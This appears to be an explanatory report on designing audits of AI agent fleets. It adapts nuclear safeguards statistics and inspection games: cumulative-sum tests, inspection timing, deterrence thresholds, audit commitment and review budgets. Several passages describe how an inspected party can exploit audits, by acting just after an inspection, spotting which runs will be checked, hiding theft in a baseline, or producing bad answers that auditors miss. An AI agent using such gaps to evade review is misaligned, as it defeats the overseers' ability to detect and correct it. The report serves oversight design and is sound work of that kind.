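If such a test were repeated forever, it would eventually raise a false alarm. Safeguards researchers therefore describe a repeated test by its *average run length*, the average number of tests until an alarm. When nothing is wrong and the results are independent, this average is 1/α, or 20 weeks for the weekly test.

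To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% over a year, the organisation must reduce α to about 0.1% a week. In the earlier example of money unaccounted for, innocent differences between the bank's records and the agents' logs had a standard deviation of $2,000 a week. Reducing α would raise the alarm threshold from $3,300 to $6,200, making small thefts harder to detect.

The organisation could instead add up the 52 differences and test the total once. If the differences are independent, the total has a standard deviation of √52 × $2,000, or about $14,400. The table compares the two methods, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm over the year.

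| Test | Alarm threshold | Chance of detecting $1,000 missing every week | Chance of detecting $10,000 missing in one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | $6,200 | 22% | 97% |
| Once a year | $23,700 | 98% | 17% |

The yearly test is much better at detecting the slow theft because the missing money adds up in full, while the innocent differences partly cancel. But it can't detect it until the end of the year, by which time $52,000 is gone.

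### The cumulative-sum test

A *cumulative-sum test*, or Page's test, is a compromise between the two. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954, and manufacturers use it to notice when a production process has gone wrong. Each week, the organisation adds the new difference, X, to a running total, S, and subtracts a fixed allowance, k. If the total falls below zero, it goes back to zero:

new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + X − k)

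When S exceeds a limit, h, the alarm sounds. *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) shows how to choose the allowance, k, by comparing the test with an older one. The allowance should be halfway between the average difference when nothing is wrong and the average under the loss the test is meant to detect. For a loss of $1,000 a week, k is $500.

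In the table below, h is $17,000 and an agent starts taking $3,000 a week in week 4.

| Week | Difference (X) | Running total (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$1,000 | $0 |
| 2 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| 3 | −$2,500 | $0 |
| 4 | $4,000 | $3,500 |
| 5 | $1,500 | $4,500 |
| 6 | $5,000 | $9,000 |
| 7 | $3,500 | $12,000 |
| 8 | $2,000 | $13,500 |
| 9 | $4,500 | $17,500 (alarm) |

No single week reaches the $6,200 threshold, but the running total passes its limit in the sixth week of the theft. The running total was last at zero in week 3, which suggests when the theft began.

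With these settings, a standard approximation gives one false alarm in about 1,000 weeks, roughly the same as the weekly test with the $6,200 threshold. If $1,000 a week goes missing, the cumulative-sum test takes an average of 31 weeks to raise an alarm, compared with 211 for the weekly test. But it would usually miss a single $10,000 theft because its limit is so high. An organisation that worries about both kinds of theft needs both tests, with a lower α for each.

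### Frequent balances or one long one?

In nuclear plants, successive balances are not independent. The closing stock of one period is the opening stock of the next, so an error in measuring it makes one balance too high and the other too low. Calibration errors instead shift every balance in the same direction.

Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg studied the consequences for a model reprocessing plant that handles about 10 tonnes of plutonium a year and closes its balance every five working days, over 60 of these periods. The material unaccounted for has a standard deviation of 4 kg in one period and 154 kg over all 60, mostly because of calibration errors that never cancel. Recalibrating the instruments after every period could reduce the 60-period figure to about 21 kg.

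If a diverter takes a fixed total and spreads it over the periods in the way that is hardest to detect, the test with the highest guaranteed chance of detection is a single balance over all the periods, which ignores the stocktaking in between. But this test gives a result only at the end. Avenhaus and colleagues write that inspectors who want a high probability of detection should test as late as possible, while those who want early detection need intermediate balances.

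They then compared several tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm over the 60 periods. The table shows two of them. One adds up all the balances so far and compares the total with a threshold after each period. The other is a cumulative-sum test on adjusted balances, each of which is the period's balance minus the value predicted from earlier balances.

| Loss | Chance of detection, total so far | Chance of detection, adjusted cumulative sum |
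|---|---|---|
| 50 kg over the first 40 periods | 12% | 99.8% |
| 50 kg in two blocks of six periods | 9% | 99.9% |
| 50 kg spread evenly over all 60 periods | 9% | 5% |
| 500 kg spread evenly over all 60 periods | 90% | 26% |

The adjusted test is very good at detecting a loss that starts or stops during the 60 periods. A loss that is the same in every period looks exactly like a calibration error, so the adjustment removes most of it. For the steady loss of 50 kg, the chance of an alarm is no higher than if nothing were missing. *On the effect of systematic errors in near real time accountancy* similarly found that an alarm takes at least as long during a constant loss as without one, even when inspectors know how large the calibration errors tend to be.

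A test that is very likely to detect a loss can also be slow to do so. In the first row of the table, the adjusted test almost always detects the loss, but on average it does so in the 50th period, ten periods after the loss has ended. The end of the loss triggers the alarm. With the two blocks, the first of which starts in period 10, the average alarm comes in period 14.

No single test was best for every pattern, so Avenhaus and colleagues recommend combining a test on the original balances with a test on the adjusted balances. They advise against running every available test because that would produce too many false alarms.

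Monitoring of agents can fail in the same way as the adjusted test. Suppose an organisation learns what normal spending looks like from the fleet's first three months and raises an alarm when spending changes. If an agent was already stealing during those months, the baseline includes the theft. Reviewers should therefore check a random sample of runs from that period before relying on the baseline.

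### When should inspectors come?

Some checks take too many resources to repeat every week, such as a full stocktaking or a detailed review of everything one team's agents have done, so the planner has to choose when to do them. In *Inspection Games over Time* (2020), Avenhaus and Krieger calculate which dates minimize the expected delay before detection, assuming that the operator picks the worst moment to start cheating.

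In one model, a thorough inspection at the end of the year always reveals cheating, and inspectors can make one extra visit, at the end of the first, second or third quarter. If they always come in the middle of the year, an operator who starts cheating in January or just after the visit has six months before detection. Choosing among the three dates with equal probability is no better, because an operator who starts in January still has six months on average.

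The best plan is to choose the first date with probability 1/3, the second with 1/2 and the third with 1/6. The average delay for an operator who starts in January is then:

1/3 × 3 + 1/2 × 6 + 1/6 × 9 = 5.5 months

It is also 5.5 months for an operator who plans to start at the end of the first or second quarter, so none of these dates has an advantage.

With more visits, random dates can make one inspection unnecessary. Three fixed visits at the ends of the first three quarters limit the delay to three months. Two visits at randomly chosen month-ends, with suitable probabilities, give an expected delay of 2.97 months. However, Avenhaus and Krieger point out that the delay then exceeds three months about 34% of the time. Random dates therefore suit a planner who wants a short average delay, but not one with a strict deadline.

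The calculation also assumes that the operator fixes the starting date at the beginning of the year. An operator who can wait and see might start just after an inspector leaves. If there are k visits in a period of length T, and each detects ongoing cheating with probability q, the shortest expected delay that inspectors can guarantee is then:

T/(1 + kq)

With three visits a year and perfect detection, this is three months. If q is 0.8, it is about 3.5 months, and the visits should come after about 2.8, 5.6 and 8.5 months. The gap before the end-of-year inspection is longer because that inspection is certain to detect cheating.

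Inspectors could announce these dates in advance. Random dates with the same averages would not shorten the expected delay, because an operator who knows that a visit has just ended can still respond to it. This assumes that advance notice doesn't help the operator hide anything. If a team could repair its records in the week before an audit, q would be lower for announced visits, and short notice would help.

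### Tests that allow constant checking

A manager with a live dashboard may check the results every hour and stop as soon as they look alarming. Ordinary statistical tests aren't designed for this. If the manager keeps checking a test's p-value, which measures how surprising the data would be if nothing were wrong, the test will eventually raise a false alarm.

*Anytime-valid* tests keep the false-alarm probability to at most α, however often people look at the results and whenever they stop. Such a test can be understood as a series of bets. An auditor starts with $1 and bets against the claim that nothing is wrong, and the alarm sounds if the auditor's money reaches 1/α dollars, which is $20 for α = 5%. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance of ever reaching that amount is at most α.

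Suppose an organisation accepts that agents skip a required test in 1% of code changes, and wants to know if the rate has risen to 3%. An auditor checks random code changes one at a time. Each change with a skipped test multiplies the auditor's money by 0.03/0.01, or 3, and each change without one multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. Three skipped tests in the first 17 changes would raise the alarm, as would four in the first 72. If the true rate is 3%, the alarm takes roughly 250 changes on average.

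The method works best for minor faults that are fairly common. When even one violation is serious, as with a stolen password, the organisation should investigate the first one it finds instead of waiting for the violation rate to rise.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies such tests to audits in which people choose the next case after seeing earlier results. These audits often use only 10 to 50 cases. The auditor bets that an AI system performs below a set standard on some kind of input, then draws a case of that kind. In the paper's experiments, the method sometimes reached a conclusion after 20 observations.

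Zhou and colleagues also test the auditor's claim to have a search strategy that will eventually find a weakness. If the results contradict that claim, the system passes the audit. Passing is evidence that the system has no serious weakness only if the auditor was good enough to find one.

Other researchers have used sequential tests on agents. *E-valuator* (2025) applies them to verifiers, which judge agents' work, and *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies them to groups of agents.

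### When agents change

A long good record can make a betting test slow to detect a change. In the example of skipped tests, 1,000 runs at the accepted rate of 1% would reduce the auditor's $1 to about $0.0001. If the rate then rose to 3%, the alarm would take nearly 1,000 more runs instead of 250.

Page's test avoids this by resetting its running total to zero whenever it becomes negative, so old successes can't offset new failures. However, false alarms will eventually happen again, and the organisation can only choose how far apart they are on average. Zhou and colleagues include versions of their method for detecting such a change.

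Agents' work can also change without getting worse. If the fleet starts to handle invoices from another country, its logs will contain new currencies and suppliers, and a test for any change will raise an alarm. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes methods that detect data shifts in general and a newer one that looks only for shifts that make performance worse. The newer method is more useful to reviewers, but someone has to establish whether performance has fallen. If the evidence comes from customer complaints that arrive two months later, even an ideal test will be two months late. Reviewers can find out sooner by checking a random sample of current runs.

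### Harm that can be undone and harm that can't

When harm is reversible, the organisation can put a price on delay. In the earlier invoice example, a fault in 5% of invoices overcharged customers by $10,000 a week, or $2,000 per working day. If reviewers check 100 random invoices on Friday evening, they will almost certainly find the fault, but only after the full $10,000 has been overcharged. If they check 20 each evening, they have a 64% chance of finding it on any given day. The overcharge averages about $3,100 by the time they find it, and they read at most the same number of invoices that week. The company can refund customers either way, so it only has to compare the cost of refunds and complaints with the inconvenience of daily checks.

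Such a comparison doesn't help if an agent publishes a password or deletes the only copy of a database, because the harm would already have happened even if reviewers read every log that evening.

An organisation can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying it. If it holds every payment for a day, reviewers can cancel the bad ones they find before the money leaves. At the fleet's sampling rate of 56% for payment runs and a recall of 0.8, they would stop about 45% of bad payments. That may be enough for small payments. For payments large enough to do unacceptable harm on their own, the organisation has to check every one before releasing it.

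## What changes if the inspected party responds to the inspections?

The plans so far assume that violations will happen and calculate the chance of finding them. Even the minimax plan, in which the diverter takes material wherever the checks are weakest, doesn't allow for the diverter taking nothing. A real operator might decide that cheating is too risky, or wait until the inspectors have left.

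An *inspection game* is a mathematical model that includes these choices. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes two players, an inspector with limited resources and an inspected party that may gain from breaking the rules. Each chooses the best plan it can, knowing that the other is doing the same. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys uses in arms control, accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring.

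### Two weeks and one audit

*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) analyzes a game in which an inspector can examine only a fixed number of events in a series, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. The smallest version has two periods and one inspection.

In the invented fleet, this could be a team that runs payment agents for two weeks, while reviewers have time for one full audit. The audit covers only the week in which it takes place, but it finds any violation from that week. The team can break the rules in one of the two weeks. Each week it has to decide without knowing whether an audit is under way, but by the second week it knows whether the audit happened in the first. It gains 1 from an undetected violation, loses 1 if the reviewers find the violation, and gets 0 if it complies.

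Let p be the chance that the reviewers choose the first week.

- If the team breaks the rules in the first week, it loses 1 with probability p and gains 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 − 2p.
- If the team waits and the audit takes place in the first week, it can safely break the rules in the second and gain 1. If there was no audit, one must be coming, so the team complies and gets 0. The average is p.

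The team will pick the option with the larger expected payoff, so the reviewers do best by making the two payoffs equal. Setting 1 − 2p = p gives p = 1/3, and the team's expected payoff is also 1/3. Tossing a coin (p = 1/2) would be worse for the reviewers, because the team would wait and expect 1/2.

The team's best plan is to break the rules in the first week with probability 1/3, and otherwise to wait and see. Overall, the team breaks the rules with probability 5/9, and the reviewers catch it with probability 1/9.

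All of the team's advantage comes from knowing whether the audit has happened. If the team couldn't find out, the reviewers could toss a coin, and its expected payoff would be zero.

### More audits and more violations

Dresher also solved the game for n weeks and m audits. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a version in which the team gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses b if the reviewers find it:

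team's expected gain = C(n − 1, m) / s(n, m)

chance of an audit in the first week = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m)

As before, C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. The other term is a sum:

s(n, m) = C(n, 0)b^m + C(n, 1)b^(m−1) + … + C(n, m)

Each week, the reviewers reapply the second formula to the weeks and audits they have left. With ten weeks, three audits and b = 1, they should audit in the first week with probability 46/176, or 26%. The team's expected gain is 84/176, or 0.48. A fourth audit would reduce it to 0.33.

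Von Stengel's main extension allows up to k violations with different rewards. The game ends as soon as the inspector catches one. If R₁ is the reward for the first undetected violation, R₂ for the second, and so on, the expected gain is:

(R₁C(n − 1, m) + R₂C(n − 2, m) + … + R_kC(n − k, m)) / s(n, m)

This suits a theft that is worth little until it is complete, such as collecting enough nuclear material for a bomb. Suppose a thief needs three undetected steps and only the last has any value. With ten weeks and three audits, the expected gain falls from 0.48 to 35/176, or about 0.20, because each step gives the reviewers another chance to catch the thief and end the game.

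The inspector's best audit probabilities don't depend on the number of violations or their rewards. Reviewers can therefore follow the same plan without knowing how many violations they have already missed. Von Stengel proves that this result holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward.

The best time to inspect also depends on what happens after a violator is caught. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, consider someone who has 20 truckloads of toxic waste and 20 days to dump them in a river, one a day. The inspector can watch on only one day, and a dumper who is caught pays a fine but can keep dumping. If legal disposal costs half as much as the fine, the inspector should use the only inspection on the first day with probability 1/2. In von Stengel's game with equivalent stakes, that probability is 1/21, because a violator caught on the first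 day also loses the gains from all the later days, so a small risk is enough to discourage an early violation. Suspending an agent or team after the first serious violation creates a situation closer to von Stengel's game.

### How much detection is enough to deter?

A party may prefer to comply if the risk of detection is high enough. Suppose it gains g from an undetected violation and loses L if the inspector catches it. If the chance of detection is P, its expected payoff from the violation is (1 − P)g − PL. Complying pays 0, so the party has no reason to break the rules if:

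P ≥ g/(g + L)

Avenhaus derives the same condition for arms-control treaties. The inspector needs a 50% chance of detection if the loss equals the gain, 10% if the loss is nine times the gain, and 90% if the loss is a ninth of the gain.

For the fleet, suppose a violator's gain, measured in points, equals the harm done. The table shows how large the loss must be to deter a single violation under the stratified plan.

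| Group of runs | Gain from one violation | Chance of detecting it | Loss needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 0.1 points | 0.3% | 33 points |
| Code-changing | 1 point | 3% | 33 points |
| Payment or production access | 20 points | 45% | 24 points |

The losses are similar because the plan makes each point of harm about equally risky. Someone who attempts the full 100 points of harm faces a 95% chance of detection, so a loss of just over five points is enough to deter them. Small violations are therefore the hardest to deter with a fixed penalty, although they do the least damage.

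False alarms make deterrence harder because they reduce the benefit of complying. If an innocent party has a chance α of a false alarm, which costs it F, the condition becomes:

P ≥ (g + αF)/(g + L)

With L = 9g, F = 4g and α = 5%, the necessary chance of detection rises from 10% to 12%.

Reviewers may also have to divide their effort between two teams. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* shows that the best division depends on how detection improves with effort. Reviewers should check both teams if each extra hour adds less to the chance of detection than the one before, as in random sampling for repeated violations. If each extra hour adds more, they should pick one team at random and spend all their effort on it. For example, suppose half the effort gives a 25% chance of detection and all of it gives 100%. A violation by either team then has a 25% chance of detection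 if reviewers split their effort evenly, and a 50% chance if they choose one team at random.

### Why a heavier penalty may not reduce violations

Increasing L until the deterrence condition holds prevents cheating only if the inspector keeps checking, and an inspector who expects no violations has little reason to do so.

Suppose an audit of one run costs $50. An undetected violation costs the organisation $1,000, while an audit that finds one prevents the damage. If more than 5% of runs contain violations, auditing every run is worth the money. If fewer do, no audit is. The game settles where both sides are indifferent:

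- The share of runs with violations is 50/1,000, or 5%. At any other rate, the reviewers would want to audit everything or nothing.
- The share of runs that reviewers audit is g/(g + L). At any other rate, the team would always comply or always break the rules.

The penalty, L, appears only in the formula for the audit rate. Raising it from g to 9g reduces the audit rate from 50% to 10%, but 5% of runs still contain violations. The heavier penalty discourages violations at first, but then the reviewers have less reason to audit, and violations return to the old level.

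Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, find the same effect in a model of two AI systems in training. A solver answers questions, and an auditor decides which answers to check. The solver gains Ω from a bad answer, for example because training has favoured answers that sound convincing. Its reward for an answer that passes an audit, or escapes one, is higher by S than its reward for one that fails. The auditor gains R for each bad answer it catches, but pays K for every audit and F for every false alarm. In equilibrium:

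share of good answers = (R − K)/(R + F)

share of answers audited = Ω/S

If the auditor's reward for a catch (R) is 1, K is 0.1 and F is 0.5, then 60% of answers are good, regardless of the solver's penalty (S). Doubling S halves the number of audits. Raising R to 2 would increase the share of good answers to 76%.

Agarwal and colleagues also show that this equilibrium is generally unstable when the two systems learn gradually. They therefore propose a controller that keeps changing the rewards. In their experiment, one copy of a small language model wrote code or declined to answer, and another tried to write a test that the code would fail. After each round of training, the controller chose one of eight sets of rewards.

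With the controller, wrong answers fell from 62% to 29% of all samples. With fixed rewards, they stayed at about 60%. On a separate coding benchmark, wrong answers made up 57% of samples with the controller and 84% with a fixed reward for correct answers. But the model trained with the controller declined to answer much more often and solved fewer problems overall. Each method had only one training run. The experiment shows that changing the rewards can help, but it doesn't directly test whether heavier penalties reduce auditing.

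The paradox also depends on what the inspector gains by catching a violator. Avenhaus analyses ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the transport association keeps the fines. In his model, the share of passengers without a ticket equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. For example, 2.5% of passengers would travel without paying if a check cost €1.50 and the fine was €60. Doubling the fine would halve that share.

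The Munich model also predicts that fines exactly cover the cost of checks, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time. Samples of agents' runs can likewise mislead if an agent can tell beforehand which runs reviewers will check.

### Why announcing the audit rate helps

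The inspector can avoid the paradox by announcing an audit rate and keeping to it even when the audits find nothing. The inspector sets the rate just high enough to make compliance the better option for the other party, which then complies. Von Stengel traces this idea, known as *inspector leadership*, to a 1966 paper by the mathematician Michael Maschler.

The table shows what this does in the example with $50 audits.

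| | Loss equal to the gain | Loss nine times the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rate without commitment | 50% | 10% |
| Runs with violations | 5% | 5% |
| Average cost to the organisation per run | $50 | $50 |
| Audit rate with commitment | Just over 50% | Just over 10% |
| Runs with violations | None | None |
| Average cost to the organisation per run | About $25 | About $5 |

With commitment, a heavier penalty does help, because the organisation needs fewer audits to prevent violations. The team's expected payoff is zero either way, but without commitment some of its runs contain violations, which harm the organisation.

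Committing to an audit plan cannot prevent violations after the audits run out. In the game with two weeks and one audit, suppose that a violation still harms the organisation when reviewers catch it, but half as much as an undetected one. Without commitment, the team breaks the rules with probability 7/9. If the reviewers commit to auditing the first week with probability 1/3, the team complies in that week and breaks the rules in the second only if the audit has already happened. The probability of a violation falls to 1/3 and the organisation's expected loss halves, while the team's expected payoff stays the same.

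Commitment also matters when the inspector's tests can produce false alarms. Avenhaus shows that full compliance is not an equilibrium in this case unless the inspector can commit, because the inspector gains nothing from checking an honest party and risks false alarms. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, also assume that the inspector announces the procedure, and conclude that the inspected party will comply under reasonable conditions.

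*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) applies the same idea to large groups. Its "agents" are any strategic parties, such as people applying for benefits, not specifically AI systems. An authority announces how often it will audit each kind of claim, and the applicants then decide what to claim. If several outcomes are possible, the authority plans for the one that is worst for itself.

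In one example, half the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. An applicant who qualifies for 1 but claims 2 receives 2, minus a penalty of 4 if audited. With an audit rate of p, lying brings this applicant 2 − 4p on average and honesty brings 1, so applicants are honest if p is above 25%. At exactly 25% those who qualify for 1 are indifferent, and if they all lie, the authority's result is only 0.25. Slightly above 25%, it is almost 1.88. An organisation that relies on deterrence should therefore set its audit rate a little above the calculated threshold.

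Das and colleagues prove that a larger penalty never worsens the best result the authority can achieve. If the penalty doubles, the authority can halve its audit rates, which saves money without changing the applicants' incentives. The proof assumes that applicants know the rates and that every audit reveals the truth. Das and colleagues leave the case where audits make mistakes to future work.

A fixed number of audits can be less effective than a fixed rate. In the same example, suppose the authority can audit only 20% of applicants. If everyone is honest, half claim the larger payment, and the authority can audit 40% of those claims, which is enough to keep applicants honest. But if everyone claims the larger payment, it can audit only 20% of the claims, so lying pays. A team of reviewers that can handle 1,000 alarms a week has the same weakness, because a wave of violations lowers the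 chance that it will review any given one. Sampling a fixed share of all runs avoids this.

An organisation could make its commitment credible by publishing its sampling rate, reserving the reviewers' time in advance and letting an outsider verify the random draw. It should also report how many logs reviewers actually read, because managers will be tempted to give the reviewers other work after a year of clean audits.

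### Making compliance cheaper

An organisation can discourage cheating by making the rules easier to follow, as well as by making cheating riskier. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) study a firm that scores applicants and can audit the information they provide. An applicant can reach the required score honestly or by faking. An applicant gains more by faking if its cost plus the expected loss from detection is lower than the cost of the honest route.

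In their example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a report of assets at a cost of 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1 and getting caught costs 1, so a caught applicant is 2 worse off than an accepted one. At an audit rate of 5%, the expected cost of faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes the report. At 40%, it is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The two options cost the same at an audit rate of (0.6 − 0.2)/2, or 20%.

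If the credential cost only 0.3, an audit rate of 5% would be enough. Similarly, if a team skips required tests because they take all day, faster tests could reduce the auditing needed to make the team run them.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also find that the best audit rate may not deter all cheating. People with little to lose are the hardest to deter, and raising everyone's audit rate to deter them may cost more than it saves. Once the rate is high enough to deter all cheating, more audits only produce more false accusations.

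Applicants respond only to the audit rate multiplied by the stakes, but combinations with the same product can affect honest people differently. An audit rate of 40% with stakes of 2 deters as much cheating as a rate of 10% with stakes of 8. If false accusations are proportional to audits, the second combination produces a quarter as many. But if the harm from each false accusation grows with the square of the stakes, the total harm is four times as great. A firm that doesn't bear this harm will prefer rare audits with severe penalties, while someone who cares about everyone's welfare will prefer more frequent audits with milder penalties.

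These results assume that applicants know the audit rate and that the chance of detection depends on what they fake, not on how much. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti argue that if applicants underestimate the rate, hiding it generally won't deter more cheating than disclosing it.

### Who is the inspected party?

Deterrence works only if the inspected party can weigh gains against losses, as a state or a plant operator can. A fleet of AI agents has at least four possible inspected parties, and deterrence makes sense for only some of them.

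An agent may also make mistakes, such as misreading an invoice. Reviewers can't deter these mistakes by checking more often. The remedy is to correct the instructions, repair a tool or retrain the model. But mistakes can help solve the commitment problem. In the example with $50 audits, if at least 5% of runs contain costly mistakes, auditing is worthwhile even when nobody is cheating, and the same audits will discourage a team that might otherwise cheat.

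Other agents may pursue an aim that conflicts with the rules, such as getting a task approved whether or not the work is good. Deterrence can work only if the agent's behaviour depends on the chance of detection and detection leaves the agent worse off. Agarwal and colleagues use "penalty" to mean an update to the model during training that makes the punished behaviour less likely. They don't assume that the model thinks about rewards. Such a penalty has limits because, in their formal model, a bad answer that escapes an audit gets the same reward as a good one. If the auditor misses a particular kind of bad answer, training may even encourage such answers.

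Once a deployed model has stopped learning, punishing it for one run may have no effect on the next. Shutting the agent down or removing its permissions still protects the organisation, but may not deter other agents. Even if the deterrence formula predicts that a person would comply, reviewers shouldn't assume that an agent will.

Deterrence makes most sense for the team or supplier that runs the agents, because people and companies respond to money and reputation. A penalty could be a fine, a lost contract or the loss of permission to run agents without approval. If a supplier saves $20,000 by skipping a safety check but would lose a net $180,000 if the customer found out, a 10% chance of detection is enough to cancel the expected gain. A supplier that has to pay for damage also has a reason to prevent its agents' mistakes as well as deliberate violations. But a very large penalty might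 encourage the supplier to hide mistakes instead of reporting them.

The fourth possibility is an outsider who manipulates an agent, for example through a misleading document. Punishing the agent would not affect this person, and the organisation may never learn who it was. If the outsider has nothing to lose, L is zero and only certain detection would deter the attempt. A possible penalty is blocking an account or, if the outsider can be identified, taking legal action. It may be more effective to limit what an attacker can gain or to make each attempt more expensive. If an attempt costs A, the deterrence condition becomes:

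P ≥ (g − A)/(g + L)

With no penalty, an attack that costs $500 and could bring in $1,000 is worthwhile unless the chance of stopping it is at least 50%. If the organisation limits payments to $600, a chance of about 17% is enough. An attacker who wants to cause damage rather than make money may not be deterred, so the organisation then has to rely on detecting and blocking the attack.

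## How do a detection goal and a review budget combine into one plan?

Safeguards planners start with the harm they must detect and work out how many checks that takes. Managers usually start with the number of reviewers they can pay for. A plan has to reconcile the two, and the methods in the earlier sections fit together in this order:

1. Choose the goal amount, the time limit and the chance of detection before working out their cost. For the invented fleet, these are 100 points of harm, one week and 95%. If a single event would be unacceptable, such as a leaked password, put a control on every run instead of relying on the sample.
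2. Compare the register of runs with outside records, then sort the runs into groups by how much harm each could do.
3. Send planted cases through the whole process to measure recall, and measure the false-positive rate on ordinary runs.
4. Calculate the random checks for each group with the stratified formula, and divide them by the reviewers' recall.
5. Set each group's alarm threshold so that reviewers have time to read every alarm.
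6. Add up the hours. If they exceed the budget, change the goal or the budget, and write down which.
7. Decide in advance who can suspend agents after a violation and what reviewers will check next.

### A budget of 1,000 hours

Earlier examples allowed ten minutes per log, but a budget should allow more, say 15 minutes, so that reviewers can compare the log with the systems the agent changed and record what they found. *Analysis of the Impact of Safeguards Criteria* (Mullen and Reardon, 1981) also allowed 15 minutes for a simple test of a nuclear item.

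If reviewers never miss a violation, the fleet's plan needs 9,858 checks a week. At 15 minutes each, they take about 2,465 hours, or full-time work for 62 people. Suppose the organisation can pay for only 1,000 hours a week, enough for 25 people to do 4,000 checks. Solving the stratified formula for β instead of the sample size gives 1,003 checks of read-only runs, 998 of code-changing runs and 1,999 of payment runs. The chance of detecting 100 points of harm is then about 67%.

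| Hours a week | Checks | Chance of detecting 100 points | Harm detected with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2,000 | 42% | 550 points |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 67% | 270 points |
| 1,500 | 6,000 | 82% | 175 points |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 91% | 125 points |
| 2,465 | 9,858 | 95% | 100 points |

The organisation can describe the 1,000-hour plan as having a 67% chance of detecting 100 points or a 95% chance of detecting about 270 points. Both are true, but managers have to openly accept one of them. If they fund 4,000 checks and keep both "95%" and "100 points" in the policy, the policy will overstate the chance of detection.

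Allowing more time for detection also means accepting more harm. If violations did 100 points of harm every week, reviewers would have a 96% chance of finding one within three weeks, but by then the harm would have reached 300 points.

The payment limit described earlier would close some of the gap without adding checks. If it halved the possible harm from a payment run, from 20 points to 10, the same 4,000 checks, redivided among the groups, would have a 77% chance of detecting 100 points. Halving the weight without changing the limit would also produce the 77% figure, but it would add no protection.

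### What imperfect reviewers and alarms cost

Now suppose reviewers recognise 80% of the violations they read and must also handle the monitor's alarms. With the separate thresholds described earlier, the monitor raises about 1,000 alarms a week, which take 250 hours. That leaves 750 hours for 3,000 random checks.

| Use of the 1,000 hours | Random checks | Chance of detecting 100 points from random checks | Harm detected with 95% probability |
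|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewers, no alarms | 4,000 | 67% | 270 points |
| Recall of 0.8, no alarms | 4,000 | 59% | 340 points |
| Recall of 0.8, 250 hours for alarms | 3,000 | 48% | 460 points |

Reviewing the alarms in the last row can still be a good use of time. At its payment threshold, the invented monitor flags 94% of the violations it was designed to recognise. If the monitor's misses and the reviewers' misses are independent, together they would almost certainly catch at least one of five such violations. The 48% applies to violations that the monitor can't recognise. Restoring that figure to 95% would take 12,321 random checks, and the whole plan, including the alarms, would need about 3,330 hours.

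Assumptions about reviewers can greatly change the review load in other systems too. *READY or Not* (2026) tested 496 policies for deciding which of an agent's cases go to a person. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to review by 23 percentage points, to 76%. At the lower rate, 311 of the policies sent every case to a person.

When alarms surge, managers may be tempted to cut random checks, since nobody is waiting for the results. If alarms doubled to 2,000 a week and reviewers read them all, only 2,000 random checks would remain, and the chance of detection would fall from 48% to 35%. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. Above that load, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The organisation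 could also reserve a fixed number of hours for random checks.

Cutting random checks can increase the total work. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) examined systems that may decide transactions automatically only when recent audits provide enough evidence that this is safe. In one dataset, raising the audit rate from 5% to 10% reduced the share of transactions that people reviewed from 27.0% to 23.2%, because the extra evidence allowed more automation. At an audit rate of 30%, the share rose to 37.6%. In two other datasets, low audit rates left people reviewing nearly everything.

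Real review budgets can cover a tiny share of a fleet's work. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that each week Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of internal agents' work, and people review about 50 of them. They estimate that those 50 are at most about one in every million transcripts on the company's most-used internal platform. If 100 of the 100,000 flags were correct and people chose 50 flags at random, they would have about a 5% chance of seeing a correct one. AI models actually filter and summarise the flags first, so the real chance depends heavily on those steps, which Anthropic says it has not evaluated extensively.

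### Which parameters matter most?

A planner with a little more money could spend it on more checks, better checks or a lower goal amount. Mullen and Reardon, of the Pacific Northwest Laboratory, studied such choices for the IAEA with a computer model of a plant that makes low-enriched uranium fuel. They gave seven parameters low, middle and high values and calculated the results for 62 cases. Varying several parameters at once let them see how the effect of one depended on another.

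| Parameter | Range | Effect on the chance of detection | Effect on inspection cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector's measurement errors | Best to worst plausible | Largest | Minimal |
| Goal amount | 25 to 125 kg of uranium-235 | Large | Large |
| Uranium processed a year | 200 to 600 tonnes | Large | Largest |
| Planned chance of a miss (β) | 1% to 10% | Slight | Moderate |
| False-alarm probability (α) | 1% to 10% | Minor | Very slight |
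| Operator's measurement errors | Best to worst plausible | Very little | Minimal |
| Share that must be missing for a quick test to notice | 20% to 40% | Not significant | Slight |

The planned chance of detection had little effect on the chance inspectors achieved. In one case with every parameter at its middle value, inspectors planned for about a 95% chance and achieved 18%, although the plant's measurements met the international standard. The systematic errors in the inspectors' instruments were too large for a plant of this size. Mullen and Reardon concluded that inspectors seldom achieved the detection goal at this plant.

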